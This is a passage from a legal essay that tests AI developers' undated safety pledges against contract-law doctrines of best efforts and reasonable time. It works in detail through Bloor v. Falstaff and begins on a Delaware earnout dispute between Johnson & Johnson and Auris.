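# Best efforts and reasonable time in contract law as tests for AI developers' undated safety promises

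## What contract law needs before it can call a promise broken

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit (The Next Web, 2018), published a charter that said it was "committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It set no deadline for the research and didn't say how much would be enough, leaving unclear when, and by what measure, anyone could call the promise broken.

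Courts have faced much the same question about ordinary commercial promises for well over a century, in disputes ranging from unloading a ship to selling beer. They answer it with two doctrines. One governs efforts clauses, which require a party to try, to a stated standard, without guaranteeing the result. The strongest-sounding standard is "best efforts". The other doctrine applies when a contract names no date for performance, in which case the court sets a period called an implied reasonable time.

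Most undated safety pledges by AI developers are probably not contracts, and no court appears to have applied the best-efforts or reasonable-time doctrine to one. Testing the pledges against these doctrines is therefore reasoning by analogy. The analogy works because a lawsuit involves two separate questions, whether the promisor did what its words called for and whether anyone has a right to sue over it. A company can do far less than a best-efforts standard would demand and still owe no damages if its promise was not legally binding.

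### How a promise becomes binding

American courts give great weight to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, although it is not a statute. It is a summary of judge-made contract law issued in 1981 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* reprints its opening definitions. A contract is a promise whose breach the law remedies, or whose performance the law recognises as a duty. A promise is a manifestation of intention to act, or to refrain from acting, in a specified way, which justifies the other side in understanding that the speaker has made a commitment. The promisor makes the promise, and the promisee receives it.

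It is unclear whether some AI pledges are promises, and to whom they are made. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Read literally, that is a preference. But in their next sentence, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they called it a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make, and a reader could fairly treat it as one. It is harder to say who the promisee is, because a blog post is addressed to everybody.

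A contract also needs agreement between its parties. In *Bailey v. West* (1969), the first case in Verkerke's materials, a Rhode Island farmer boarded a lame racehorse for four years and sent the bills to a man who had bought the horse and then tried to return it. The farmer knew from the first day that the ownership was in dispute, and for some time he also billed the original seller. The state's supreme court found no mutual agreement and no intent to promise, and denied the farmer even the five months of board that the trial judge had allowed. The farmer's work and expectation of payment did not make the other man a promisor.

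The next element is consideration, which is what the promisee gives or gives up in exchange for the promise. Under the first Restatement, as quoted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Contracts I*, consideration can be an act, a forbearance, a change in someone's legal position, or a return promise, provided that the parties bargained for it. Courts generally refuse to enforce gift promises because the promisee gave nothing in return. OpenAI's charter looks much like a gift promise where ordinary readers are concerned, since they gave nothing for it. A donor who gave money specifically in exchange for the charter's commitment would have a better argument.

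Finally, the terms must be definite enough. According to an NYU Law course outline, the Restatement treats terms as reasonably certain if they give a basis for finding a breach and choosing a remedy. The parties can leave many terms open, even the price, if they provide a way to settle them by the time performance is due. Undated pledges fit this requirement poorly, because a court can't enforce a promise if nobody can tell what would count as a breach.

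A promise without consideration can still bind its maker through promissory estoppel, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Contracts II* describes as a substitute for consideration. The promisor must have had reason to expect that someone would rely on the promise, that person must have relied on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. In *Conrad v. Fields* (2007), the Minnesota Court of Appeals applied the rule in favor of a woman who had given up her job and salary to attend law school because a wealthy friend promised to pay her tuition. Few readers of an AI company's charter could show a similar loss. An engineer who turned down another job because of the safety pledge might have a case, but someone who merely felt reassured by it would not.

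### Results, efforts and time

Whether a statement counts as a promise can depend on its wording. The standard example is *Hawkins v. McGee*, a 1929 New Hampshire case excerpted in Open Casebook's *Remedies*. Before an operation, a surgeon estimated how long the patient's treatment would last, but it took longer. The court treated the estimate as opinion or prediction, which created no liability. The patient's side also testified that the surgeon had guaranteed "a hundred per cent perfect hand". If he said those words and meant them at face value, he promised a result.

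A promise to try falls between a bare prediction and a guarantee. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body in Rome that publishes model rules for international commercial contracts, distinguishes a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. Under its rules, which UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article* reproduces, a party with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. UNILEX lists four factors for deciding which duty a contract creates: how the parties expressed the obligation, the price and other terms, how much risk is normally involved in achieving the result, and how far the other party can influence performance.

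By those factors, OpenAI's research pledge looks more like a promise of effort than a promise of a result. Safe AGI is a highly uncertain goal, and ordinary readers paid OpenAI nothing that might cover the risk of failure. But the word "required" could support reading the pledge as a promise of a result. If AGI arrived and proved unsafe, a critic could argue that OpenAI had not done the research required. The wording is ambiguous, though a court would probably hesitate to find so large a guarantee in one word.

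The classification also determines what each side must prove. DiMatteo, Infantino and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Effort in Contract Performance*, trace the distinction in French law to a proposal by the scholar René Demogue in the early twentieth century. A French promisor that owes a result is liable for missing it unless it proves that an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside event prevented performance. If the promisor owes only effort, the claimant must show that the promisor tried less hard than a reasonable person would have. The contract's own label is not always decisive. One French courier firm had promised only its best efforts to deliver on time, but it delivered a customer's construction bid late and the customer lost the job. France's Court of Cassation held that the firm owed a result whatever its terms said, since express delivery would otherwise be pointless. DiMatteo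 and colleagues suspect that French judges sometimes decide who should pay before choosing the category.

Some promises call for a single act, such as delivering a cargo or publishing a report. If the contract names no date, a court can imply a reasonable time, and the promisor is in breach if that time runs out before the act is done. Other promises create a continuing duty, which has no completion date. OpenAI's research pledge reads most naturally as a duty of this kind, at least until AGI exists and is safe, so a critic could not simply wait for a deadline to pass. The critic would have to choose a period and show that the company was not doing the work during it. By contrast, Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival developer, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier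 model to improve future ones. Anyone who knew when the wait began and ended could check whether Anthropic had kept that pledge.

### Breach and damages

A party breaches a contract when it fails to perform a duty that has fallen due. Some duties fall due only if another event happens first, which the Restatement, as reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, calls a condition. OpenAI's charter makes a conditional promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Until such a project appears, OpenAI has nothing to perform under that promise. Its research pledge has no condition, so on a natural reading that duty began on the day of publication.

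The usual remedy for breach is money. Courts mostly protect what the Restatement, as quoted in Open Casebook, calls the expectation interest, by trying to put the promisee in as good a position as if the contract had been performed. In *Hawkins v. McGee*, the damages were the difference in value between the perfect hand the surgeon had promised and the hand the patient was left with. A court may instead protect the reliance interest and repay what the promisee lost by relying on the contract. Either sum would be hard to calculate for a member of the public who was hoping for more safety research.

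A promisee who proves only weak effort may recover nothing. In *National Data Payment Systems Inc v. Meridian Bank* (Alito 2000), Meridian had agreed to sell its merchant credit card business and had promised its best efforts to close the deal. Either side could walk away if the deal had not closed by 30 October 1995. Early that October, another bank announced that it was taking over Meridian, and it wanted to keep the card business. A Meridian executive later testified to a "game plan" of letting the deadline pass. But the buyer had not tried to schedule a closing before the deadline, and it did not make up its mind until 3 November. Alito, then a federal appeals judge, rejected the claim because the buyer had no evidence that the deal would have closed in time if Meridian had behaved better. He therefore did not need to decide whether the game plan itself fell short of best efforts, which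 is the first question for someone who only wants to know whether a promisor kept its word.

### An effort duty that nobody wrote down

Courts fill gaps in contracts with default terms, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. The Restatement's general rule is that courts supply a term that is reasonable in the circumstances. They can imply a duty of effort in this way, and the classic example is a dispute over fashion endorsements.

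Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, was a designer whose name helped to sell dresses and parasols. She gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsement on other people's designs and to market her own, in return for half the profits. The arrangement ran for at least a year from 1 April 1915, then from year to year unless ended by 90 days' notice. Wood sued when she endorsed fabrics and dresses without telling him and kept the proceeds. She answered that there was no contract, because Wood had never promised to do anything.

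In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), Cardozo, writing for a 4–3 majority of New York's highest court, accepted Lady Duff-Gordon's point that Wood had not expressly promised to use reasonable efforts. He still found an implied promise, calling the contract "instinct with an obligation", mainly because Lady Duff-Gordon would get nothing if Wood did nothing. She had barred herself from her own market for at least a year, and her only payment was a share of whatever Wood brought in. Cardozo also pointed to a recital that Wood had a business organisation suited to the task, and to Wood's promise to account for the money every month.

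Wood sued, and he needed the implied duty because it was the consideration that made Lady Duff-Gordon's promise binding on her. The decision therefore establishes that a contract can impose a duty of effort without stating it. Nobody in the case accused Wood of idleness, so the decision leaves open how much effort such a duty requires.

The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on which American states base their law of sales, later included the same idea in section 2-306(2). The Maine Legislature's *Output, requirements and exclusive dealings* requires the seller in an exclusive-dealing agreement "to use best efforts to supply the goods" and the buyer to use best efforts to promote their sale, unless they agree otherwise. Cardozo had spoken of reasonable efforts, but the Code's official comment brings the two standards closer by explaining the duty as reasonable effort and due diligence.

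This reasoning applies only partly to AI pledges. Cardozo inferred a duty to make efforts from one party's exclusive rights and the other's dependence on him, but the readers of OpenAI's charter gave the company no exclusive right. OpenAI also expressly promised to do research, so no one needs to infer that promise, but it did not specify the standard of effort.

### Good faith and best efforts

Every American contract carries an implied covenant of good faith, the unwritten duty not to defeat the other side's fair expectations under the contract. Best efforts is a different and heavier duty. The treatise writer E. Allan Farnsworth, whom Mondaq quotes, wrote that good faith is centrally about honesty and fairness, and best efforts about diligence. A distributor who sincerely believes a product is hopeless, says so openly and leaves it in the warehouse may well have acted in good faith, but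 has not been diligent. In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979), Judge Friendly likewise treated a best-efforts clause as an obligation beyond good faith.

Thau (2021), in *Is This Really the Best We Can Do*, finds that American courts variously define best efforts as good faith, diligence or all reasonable efforts. Many courts see no difference between "best" and "reasonable" efforts, and in 1997 a federal court in New Jersey called that debate a matter of semantics. An English judge drew a more useful distinction in *Rhodia v. Huntsman* (2007), which Mondaq also discusses. A promise to use reasonable endeavours (the British word for efforts) probably obliges a party to take one reasonable course, while a promise to use best endeavours probably obliges it to take every reasonable course.

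The choice of standard would change what evidence a critic needs to show that OpenAI broke its research pledge. Under good faith, the critic would look for signs that the company never meant the pledge or misled people about it. Sincerity would not be enough under a diligence standard, so the critic would also need to know what research the company funded and what it could have done but didn't. Most of that information is inside the company. OpenAI used the language of diligence once in its charter, when it promised to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among its employees and stakeholders, but it used no such word in the sentence about safety research.

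## Bloor v. Falstaff: best efforts with no sales target

*An Effort To Untangle Efforts Standards Under Delaware Law* (Salem, 2018) treats *Bloor v. Falstaff* as one of the leading American cases on efforts clauses. The contract expressly promised best efforts, so the judges did not have to infer the promise, as Cardozo had in *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*. But it set no sales target or advertising budget. Falstaff, a brewing company, kept selling the beer it had promised to promote but sold much less of it, and the courts had to decide whether that broke the promise.

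In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.* (1978), Judge Brieant of the Southern District of New York heard the case without a jury and ruled against Falstaff. Both sides appealed. In 1979 Judge Friendly upheld the ruling for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. New York law applied under the contract, so both judges relied mainly on that state's precedents.

### A purchase price that depended on sales

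P. Ballantine & Sons, of Newark, New Jersey, made low-priced beer mainly for the north-eastern states. Its sales began to fall in 1961, and from 1965 it lost money. In 1969 Investors Funding Corporation, a property company that knew nothing about brewing, bought the business for $16.29 million. It raised advertising spending to about $1 million a year and sales grew, but Ballantine lost $15.5 million in 33 months, none of them profitable. Meanwhile, five national brewers were taking market share from smaller firms.

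Falstaff bought the Ballantine brands and distribution system, but not the brewery, in March 1972. According to Brieant, the two sides negotiated the deal in a single session of 33 or 34 hours. Falstaff paid $4 million at once and agreed to a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel of Ballantine sold over the next six years. It also promised to use its best efforts "to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". If it "substantially discontinued" distribution of the beer, it would owe $1.1 million for each year left in the six. Lawyers call this a liquidated damages clause because it fixes in advance the sum due on a particular event.

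During the talks the seller had also asked for a minimum royalty, but it dropped that demand when Falstaff agreed to buy a debt of about $830,000 that a Pennsylvania distributor owed for beer. The royalty part of the seller's price therefore depended on how hard Falstaff worked at selling Ballantine.

Falstaff had reasons to prefer its own label. At some point it began filling Ballantine Beer containers with Falstaff beer, and by the time of the trial the two products differed only in name. A barrel sold as Falstaff brought in about $4.20 more than one sold as Ballantine, even before counting the royalty Falstaff owed on Ballantine sales. When a customer switched from Ballantine to Falstaff, the company therefore made more money and the seller lost royalties.

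### What the new owner changed

For three years Falstaff ran the brands much as the previous owner had. It kept spending about $1 million a year on Ballantine advertising and kept delivering to small shops and bars in its own trucks, although most brewers left that work to independent distributors. Sales fell anyway, and Falstaff put its losses on the brands at $22 million by June 1975. In March 1975 it could not meet its payroll. Paul Kalmanovitz, a businessman with 40 years in the industry, advanced $3 million to cover the most pressing debts, put in another $10 million, and took control of the board.

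Kalmanovitz wanted to make beer and spend as little as possible on selling it. He cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million to $115,000 a year and reduced the sales staff. Falstaff stopped setting goals for the salesmen who remained. In late 1975 it closed four of its six delivery depots, including the one in North Bergen, New Jersey. That depot served the New York area and was apparently losing about $2.2 million a year. Nobody studied how the closures would affect Ballantine's sales. Falstaff's president testified that the company was prepared to lose the whole New York and New Jersey metropolitan market for both its own brand and Ballantine.

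Ballantine recorded no sales in New York City in September 1975. Falstaff then let an independent distributor, Thomas Fatato, take over there. Fatato served at most 2,000 of the 15,000 or more retail accounts that North Bergen had supplied, and he owned a competing brand on which he earned the brewer's profit as well as the distributor's. That autumn John Molyneux, general manager of the beer importer Guinness-Harp, travelled to San Francisco and proposed to distribute nearly all the Ballantine products to about 13,000 of New York City's 15,000 licensed retailers. He testified that he could have done so profitably at the prices Kalmanovitz quoted. Falstaff first left open the possibility of letting Guinness-Harp collect beer from its Rhode Island brewery, but withdrew even that four days later, explaining that it wanted to give Fatato a chance.

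Kalmanovitz summed up his sales policy in words that both judges quoted: "We sell beer, F.O.B. the brewery. You come and get it." F.O.B. here means the buyer collects the beer and pays for transport. When asked whether leaving all promotion to the distributors was consistent with best efforts, a Falstaff vice-president replied that it was not the way to sell beer.

Friendly put Ballantine's sales 29.72% below their 1974 level in 1975 and 45.81% below it in 1976. He compared them with the sales of all American brewers outside the top 15, which rose 2.24% in 1975 and fell 13.08% in 1976. The trial opinion puts Ballantine's 1976 sales lower, at about 583,000 barrels, or roughly 59% below 1974. Both opinions give a 63.12% fall from 1974 to 1977.

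Falstaff itself recovered, earning $8.7 million in 1976. Over that year its working capital more than doubled, to $20.2 million, and its cash and bank deposits grew more than fivefold, to $12.1 million. In December 1975 it stopped paying royalties, to offset claims it had against the seller, including one over eleven carloads of mouldy corn grits. Brieant rejected all the claims.

The seller, by then called Balco Properties, had entered bankruptcy reorganisation in 1974. Its trustee, James Bloor, sued Falstaff in July 1976. After the trial, he dropped every complaint about Falstaff's efforts in the period before May 1975, when Kalmanovitz took over. The courts therefore never ruled on the three years in which Falstaff advertised heavily and still lost sales.

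### Whose best efforts?

At trial the two sides disagreed about what the court should measure Falstaff's efforts against. Falstaff argued that because it had promised "its" best efforts, the court should ask what a company as short of money as Falstaff could manage. Bloor wanted an outside standard, the "average, prudent, comparable" brewer. Brieant took that phrase from a 1959 film distribution case.

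Brieant looked at Falstaff's own abilities and opportunities, and also at what a prudent brewer in its position would have done. Falstaff had not promised to sell Ballantine as Anheuser-Busch might have sold it, but it had to work to the extent of its "total capabilities", which included marketing skill and experience as well as cash. He concluded that a prudent brewer would have explored the Guinness-Harp offer and kept setting sales goals, neither of which would have cost anything.

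Falstaff argued that a union contract at North Bergen prevented it from accepting Guinness-Harp. Brieant answered that the contract did not prevent an informal arrangement, since Fatato was already buying beer in Rhode Island and carrying it to New York himself. The contract would also have expired in May 1976 if Falstaff had given proper notice, and the company could not use its own negligence as an excuse. Falstaff also pointed out that it had raised the number of distributors carrying Ballantine from 106 to 644, but Brieant gave this little weight because sales had fallen as the number of distributors rose.

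He found that Falstaff had been in breach since September 1975. In a footnote he added that financial hardship does not excuse a party from performing a contract, even if it leads to insolvency. That footnote became Falstaff's main ground of appeal.

### Friendly on losses and self-interest

Falstaff's lawyers told the appeals court that Brieant had in effect ordered the company to keep up Ballantine's volume whatever the cost. They said this contradicted *Feld v. Henry S. Levy & Sons* (1975), a decision of New York's highest court. Levy, a commercial bakery, had agreed to sell all the bread crumbs it made at one factory, and either side could cancel on six months' notice. Before giving notice, Levy stopped making crumbs as uneconomical, and the buyer sued. The court held that Levy had to act in good faith. It could stop at once if crumb production threatened the whole business, but a disappointing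 profit was no excuse. Otherwise, it could stop before cancellation only if its losses would be "more than trivial". Falstaff claimed the same freedom because its losses on Ballantine had been far more than trivial.

Friendly did not decide whether *Feld* set the limit for a best-efforts clause. He said that Brieant, despite the footnote, had not required Falstaff to bankrupt itself or even to sell Ballantine at a substantial loss. He also did not adopt the footnote's harsh rule, which came from a 1968 case about a garage serving a New York hotel's guests. He noted that the court in that case had decided only that the length of the hotel's obligation was a question for trial.

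In Friendly's own account of the duty, Falstaff first of all did not have to "spend itself into bankruptcy" for Ballantine. He thought that Brieant might have underestimated that danger in early 1975, because Kalmanovitz was buying control, and his money was therefore not an ordinary loan that any brewer could have raised. Once the danger had passed, however, Ballantine's sales were falling so steeply by any comparison that Falstaff had at least to explore whether it could slow the decline without substantial losses, and it had not done so.

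Falstaff could also give reasonable weight to its own interests. Both judges relied on *Van Valkenburgh v. Hayden Publishing Co.* (1972), in which a publisher fell out with an author, hired someone else to write a very similar book, and promoted it to the author's existing buyers. New York's highest court said that a publisher may generally pursue its own interests even if an author's royalties suffer incidentally, but that at some point the harm becomes so plain, even to the publisher, that the publisher has broken its promise to promote the book. Brieant placed Falstaff beyond that point. The comparison isn't exact, because Friendly read *Van Valkenburgh* as a case of clear bad faith, and neither judge found that Kalmanovitz had set out to hurt the seller. *Bloor* thus extends the idea to a promisor that is indifferent to the promisee's interests but doesn't deliberately act against them.

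Falstaff also argued that it had treated both labels alike. Brieant had found otherwise, partly because the company advertised Falstaff but not Ballantine in Texas and Missouri. Friendly thought this finding was a mistake, since Texas was Falstaff territory and the price cuts there were part of a promotion for a bicentennial can, but it didn't affect the result. A company may let its own brand decline if that is more profitable, but the Ballantine royalty was part of the price Falstaff had agreed to pay for the business. Even without the clause, Falstaff would have owed a good-faith effort to make substantial sales. The clause added a duty to pursue a *high* volume (Friendly's italics), which ruled out what he called a philosophy of "profit uber alles" (profit above everything) that gave no fair consideration to Ballantine's volume.

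So this clause requires at least equal treatment. A promisor that neglects the promisee's products can't defend itself by showing that it neglected its own to the same degree.

### Who has to prove what

The opinion is most useful to later claimants for how it divides the burden of proof. Normally a claimant must prove every element of a breach, which here might have meant identifying what Falstaff should have done and showing that it could have afforded it. Friendly required Bloor to show only that Falstaff "simply didn't care" about Ballantine's volume and was content to let it collapse as long as that suited the company's overall profit. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant for Ballantine's sales without financial disaster.

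Suppose Bloor had suspected that a modest radio campaign in New Jersey would have saved some sales. Under the normal rule, he would have had to estimate its cost and show that it would probably have worked. Once the burden of proof shifted to Falstaff, Falstaff had to rule out the radio campaign and every other serious possibility.

Friendly gave no reason for moving the burden to the promisor, but a good one is that the promisor has most of the evidence. It has the accounts, employs the salesmen and receives the offers from distributors, while the promisee knows little more than that its royalties are falling. The rule also gives a promisor a strong reason to investigate its options and record what it finds. Falstaff could hardly show that nothing affordable would have worked when it had never investigated. Kalmanovitz had told the court of his contempt for "studies" and "projections", and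 he had not consulted the regional manager before closing North Bergen.

The burden shifts only once the claimant proves indifference, so poor sales alone are not enough. Bloor had unusually strong evidence of indifference, because Falstaff's executives admitted under oath that they had expected to lose New York and had not studied the alternatives. He would probably have won even if he had carried the burden throughout, since Brieant had already identified particular steps that Falstaff missed, two of them free. Friendly's words also support a claimant who can prove indifference but can't name a missed step, though that claimant's case would be weaker than Bloor's.

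### Pricing the missing beer

Brieant still had to work out how much Ballantine beer Falstaff would have sold if it had kept its promise. The contract gave no number, so he looked at other brewers.

Bloor's expert, Robert Weinberg, a former vice-president of Anheuser-Busch, compared Ballantine with six groups of beers, starting from 1972, the year of the sale. Brieant moved the starting point to 1974, because Bloor had dropped his complaints about the earlier years and a 1972 base would have made Falstaff pay for them. Brieant then replaced the six groups with a simpler comparison to two brands, Rheingold and Schaefer, which the experts on both sides accepted as comparable. Like Ballantine, they were cheap beers sold mainly in the Northeast.

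The calculation assumes that, with best efforts, Ballantine's sales would have declined only as fast as those of Rheingold and Schaefer combined. In 1976 those two brands together sold 86.74% of their 1974 volume. The same share of Ballantine's 1974 volume of about 1.4 million barrels is 1,220,431 barrels. Falstaff sold 582,920, a shortfall of 637,511 barrels. At a royalty of 50 cents a barrel, Bloor lost about $318,755 for that year.

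| Period | Expected sales with best efforts (% of 1974 rate) | Ballantine's sales (% of 1974 rate) | Missing barrels | Lost royalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 1975 | 98.9 | 69.29 | 138,863 | $69,431.60 |
| 1976 | 86.74 | 41.43 | 637,511 | $318,755.00 |
| 1977 | 70.44 | 36.88 | 472,189 | $236,094.50 |
| January to March 1978 (estimates) | 50 | 30 | 70,350 | $35,175.00 |

These losses add up to $659,456.10, from which Brieant made two deductions. Brewers' salesmen had long used illegal methods to win customers, such as secret rebates to restaurant chains, and Kalmanovitz had banned these methods in 1976. A best-efforts clause does not require a company to break the law, so Brieant deducted $29,193.50 for sales that Falstaff had lost because of the ban. He deducted another $1,734.50 because a trademark dispute had stopped sales of one of the brands, Munich Beer, in early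 1978. That left $628,528.10 for the breach of the best-efforts clause. With the royalties that Falstaff had underpaid or withheld, the total award came to $1,302,310.60 plus interest.

Courts had used similar methods before. In one case Brieant cited, a record company had stopped promoting a song that had reached number 61 in the charts, and the appeals court approved statistics showing that 51% of songs that got that far later reached the top 20. In another, a car dealer who had lost a Peugeot franchise used the growth in Volvo's sales to show what the franchise might have earned.

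Friendly accepted the brewery comparison but saw its weaknesses. Rheingold had stopped production for a time in 1974, which lowered its base-year figure and made its later decline look smaller than it was. But its 1977 figures left out sales made after it changed hands late that year, which favoured Falstaff. More seriously, Schaefer had apparently kept up its sales only by taking large losses. Falstaff's lawyers had not raised this clearly enough for the court to consider it, and Friendly admitted that the award might be too high, since Falstaff did not have to do everything its rivals did. He let the award stand under an old New York rule that once a claimant has proved a breach and some loss, the other side should not escape paying because the amount is uncertain.

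That rule is easy to defend in general, because Falstaff's conduct made the true figure unknowable, but it produced an awkward result here. Falstaff did not have to sell Ballantine at a substantial loss, yet it paid damages based largely on the sales of Schaefer, which was selling its own beer at such a loss. Schaefer made up about three-quarters of the combined volume in 1974 and more than four-fifths in 1977. The award is best read as a rough estimate that errs in Bloor's favour.

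### Why Falstaff had not "discontinued" Ballantine

Bloor also claimed under the liquidated damages clause, which was worth far more, but both courts rejected the claim. If Falstaff had substantially discontinued distribution in September 1975, it would have owed $1.1 million a year for the remaining two years and seven months, or about $2.8 million.

Brieant started from the rule that a court should read a contract so that every part of it has some effect. If a steep decline in sales counted as discontinuance, the best-efforts clause would have had no effect. He thought the parties had written the $1.1 million clause for something close to a complete stop. Falstaff still sold Ballantine to anyone who would pay more than it cost to make, and part of the drop in sales came from the general decline of small brewers.

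Bloor's lawyers also argued that Falstaff had discontinued "distribution" by closing North Bergen and telling customers to collect their own beer. Friendly pointed out that, on this reading, Falstaff would have owed the money even if the new system had stopped the decline. Most brewers sold through independent wholesalers. Falstaff was at fault for not making sure that the wholesalers did nearly as well as its own trucks had. On the size of the fall, Friendly observed that the 518,899 barrels sold in 1977 were "not a negligible amount of beer".

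The contract's figures support both judges. At 50 cents a barrel, $1.1 million is the royalty on 2.2 million barrels, well above what Ballantine had sold even in 1974. Abandoning the brand would have been very expensive for Falstaff, but letting it dwindle was cheap, since the royalty on 1977's sales was only about $260,000. Without the best-efforts clause, the seller would have had little protection against a slow decline.

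### Goldberg's objection

Goldberg (2000), an economist at Columbia Law School, disputed the usual reading of the case in *In Search of Best Efforts*, and his reinterpretation later became a chapter of his book *Framing Contract Law*. In *Economics as Context for Contract Law*, Geis (2008) describes how Goldberg researches the business background of famous cases, works out what each deal was meant to achieve, and shows how the judges missed it. Geis finds that, in the chapters on when a contract binds at all, Goldberg repeatedly complains that courts use good faith to add too much to what the parties agreed.

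Goldberg (2007) states the principle behind this complaint most clearly in *Desperately Seeking Consideration*, where he argues that companies with good lawyers can protect themselves better than a judge can protect them later. A seller that depends on a buyer's volume can demand a minimum quantity, a standby charge or a payment on exit. Each of these costs the buyer something, so the seller gets a lower price elsewhere in the deal. If a court then adds protection the seller did not buy, it upsets the bargain. Goldberg complains that New York judges read good faith and best efforts as a duty to lose money, "just not too much money".

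*Feld* is his main example. Levy had offered to keep toasting its stale bread if the price rose from six cents a pound to seven, so the dispute was over a cent a pound. In his view the contract amounted to waste removal, and nobody would expect a firm to keep producing waste for the benefit of the company that hauls it away. The buyer needed little protection because it had other suppliers and could store crumbs. Levy had bought an oven for the work and had good reason to use it as long as the work was profitable.

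This reasoning has some force when applied to Ballantine. The seller had asked for a minimum royalty and then traded the demand away, which suggests that it knowingly accepted the risk of low sales. It had also negotiated a payment in case the buyer abandoned the brand completely. The North Bergen depot was losing about $2.2 million a year, while royalties on all the Ballantine beer sold in 1974 came to about $700,000. No sensible buyer and seller would have agreed in advance to keep the depot open at that loss to protect part of those royalties.

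But the opinions answer much of Goldberg's criticism. Friendly required Falstaff to look for affordable ways of replacing the depot, not to keep a ruinous one open, and Guinness-Harp had offered a replacement at no cost to Falstaff. Goldberg trusts self-interest to protect the buyer in *Feld*, but here it worked against the seller, because Falstaff earned more by selling the same beer under its own name. His strongest objection is to efforts duties that courts imply. He writes that parties who wanted a soft standard could have written one in. Falstaff and the seller did, and a court that ignored that standard would have taken away something the seller had bargained for.

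*Transactional Economics* (Gergen, Goldberg and colleagues, 2007) records a panel discussion of the book at a contracts conference. The law professor Mark Gergen predicted that Goldberg would strip back the duties of good faith and best efforts and enforce liquidated damages clauses as written. Bloor would then probably have recovered only the royalties on beer that Falstaff actually sold. Gergen doubted that judges could keep to this approach, because they find it hard to suppress the instinct to do what seems fair between the parties before them. Falstaff had regained its financial health while the brands it was still paying for declined, and few trial judges would probably have denied Bloor a further remedy.

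Goldberg's reasoning weakens the award more than the finding of breach. Brieant never estimated how much the Guinness-Harp deal, the sales goals and other affordable steps would have increased sales. He based Bloor's award on the full difference between Ballantine's sales and those of two rivals, one of which was apparently taking heavy losses to maintain its volume. The award therefore gave the seller something like the minimum royalty it had given up, based on its competitors' sales.

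### What the judges did not settle

Friendly wrote that New York law on best efforts was "far from clear" and that it was unfortunate that a federal court had to apply it. His opinion did not clarify the law, and twenty years later a federal judge in the same state, whom Salem quotes, still called the test for best efforts "murky".

One difficulty is how much loss a promisor must accept. Friendly gave three different limits when he said that Falstaff need not go bankrupt, that it had to explore steps "not involving substantial losses", and that it had to prove that any further step would have been "financially disastrous". If a company worth $100 million stood to lose $2 million on a promotion, many people would call that loss substantial but not disastrous, and the opinion doesn't make clear whether the company must run the promotion. Friendly did not need to settle the question because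 Falstaff had passed over steps that cost nothing.

The standard of comparison is also uncertain. In a later dispute over Gulf Oil's bid for Cities Service, a court quoted the Southern District of New York for the rule that best efforts means working to the extent of one's "total capabilities". This differs from comparing a company with the average prudent firm. The two tests may require about the same effort from a struggling brewer, but a company with far more money and talent than its rivals could match the average prudent firm while falling well short of its own total capabilities.

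Bloor also had yearly sales figures that he could compare with those of rival brands, and sales had fallen too steeply for the market to explain. The judges did not say how a claimant should prove indifference when the promised work produces nothing so easy to measure, or how to treat a promisor that keeps working at the task but does so slowly.

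## Two Delaware earnout cases: when slow progress is a breach and when it is not

Bloor had yearly sales figures to show what Falstaff's neglect had done. A research programme may have nothing to sell for years, and many programmes fail even when their staff work hard, so a court needs some other way to tell neglect from bad luck. Delaware judges have often faced this problem in disputes over earnouts. An earnout is part of a company's purchase price that the buyer pays only if the business reaches stated milestones after the sale, such as a regulator's approval of a new product. The buyer by then controls the product and saves money if it misses a milestone, so sellers usually ask for a promise of effort.

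Two of these disputes ended in opposite ways. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, which was developing surgical robots. In 2010 the drug company Cephalon bought Ception Therapeutics, which was developing an antibody. Auris's main robot missed every milestone, and so did the antibody in one of its two intended uses. J&J had to pay hundreds of millions of dollars because of how it ran the project, but Cephalon owed nothing.

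### What J&J promised the sellers

J&J sold surgical instruments and worried about Intuitive Surgical, because hospitals that bought Intuitive's da Vinci robot also bought Intuitive's instruments. J&J had been developing its own robot since 2012, and from 2015 it did so through a joint venture called Verb, but by late 2018 Verb was behind schedule. Auris had two robots. Monarch guides a thin scope through the airways to find lung cancer, and iPlatform was a six-armed machine for the operating room, meant to compete with da Vinci. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion of 12 January 2026 in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), Auris's managers hesitated to sell because they feared that J&J would set Verb up as iPlatform's rival. J&J assured them that it would treat Auris's robots as priority programmes.

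In February 2019 the companies agreed on $3.4 billion in cash and up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. Two milestones depended on sales and eight on clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The largest clearance payment, $400 million, was due if the FDA cleared iPlatform by the end of 2021 for one operation in the upper abdomen and one in the lower. Five more payments, of $150 million each, were for clearances covering other kinds of operation, with deadlines running to the end of 2023.

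All eight clearance milestones named "510(k) premarket notification", the FDA's quick route for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A device with no such predecessor has to go through a longer review called De Novo. Makers of surgical robots usually asked the FDA to clear a simple version for easy operations first, which the industry calls a minimum viable product. They then used it as the predecessor for more ambitious versions, and the milestones followed the same order.

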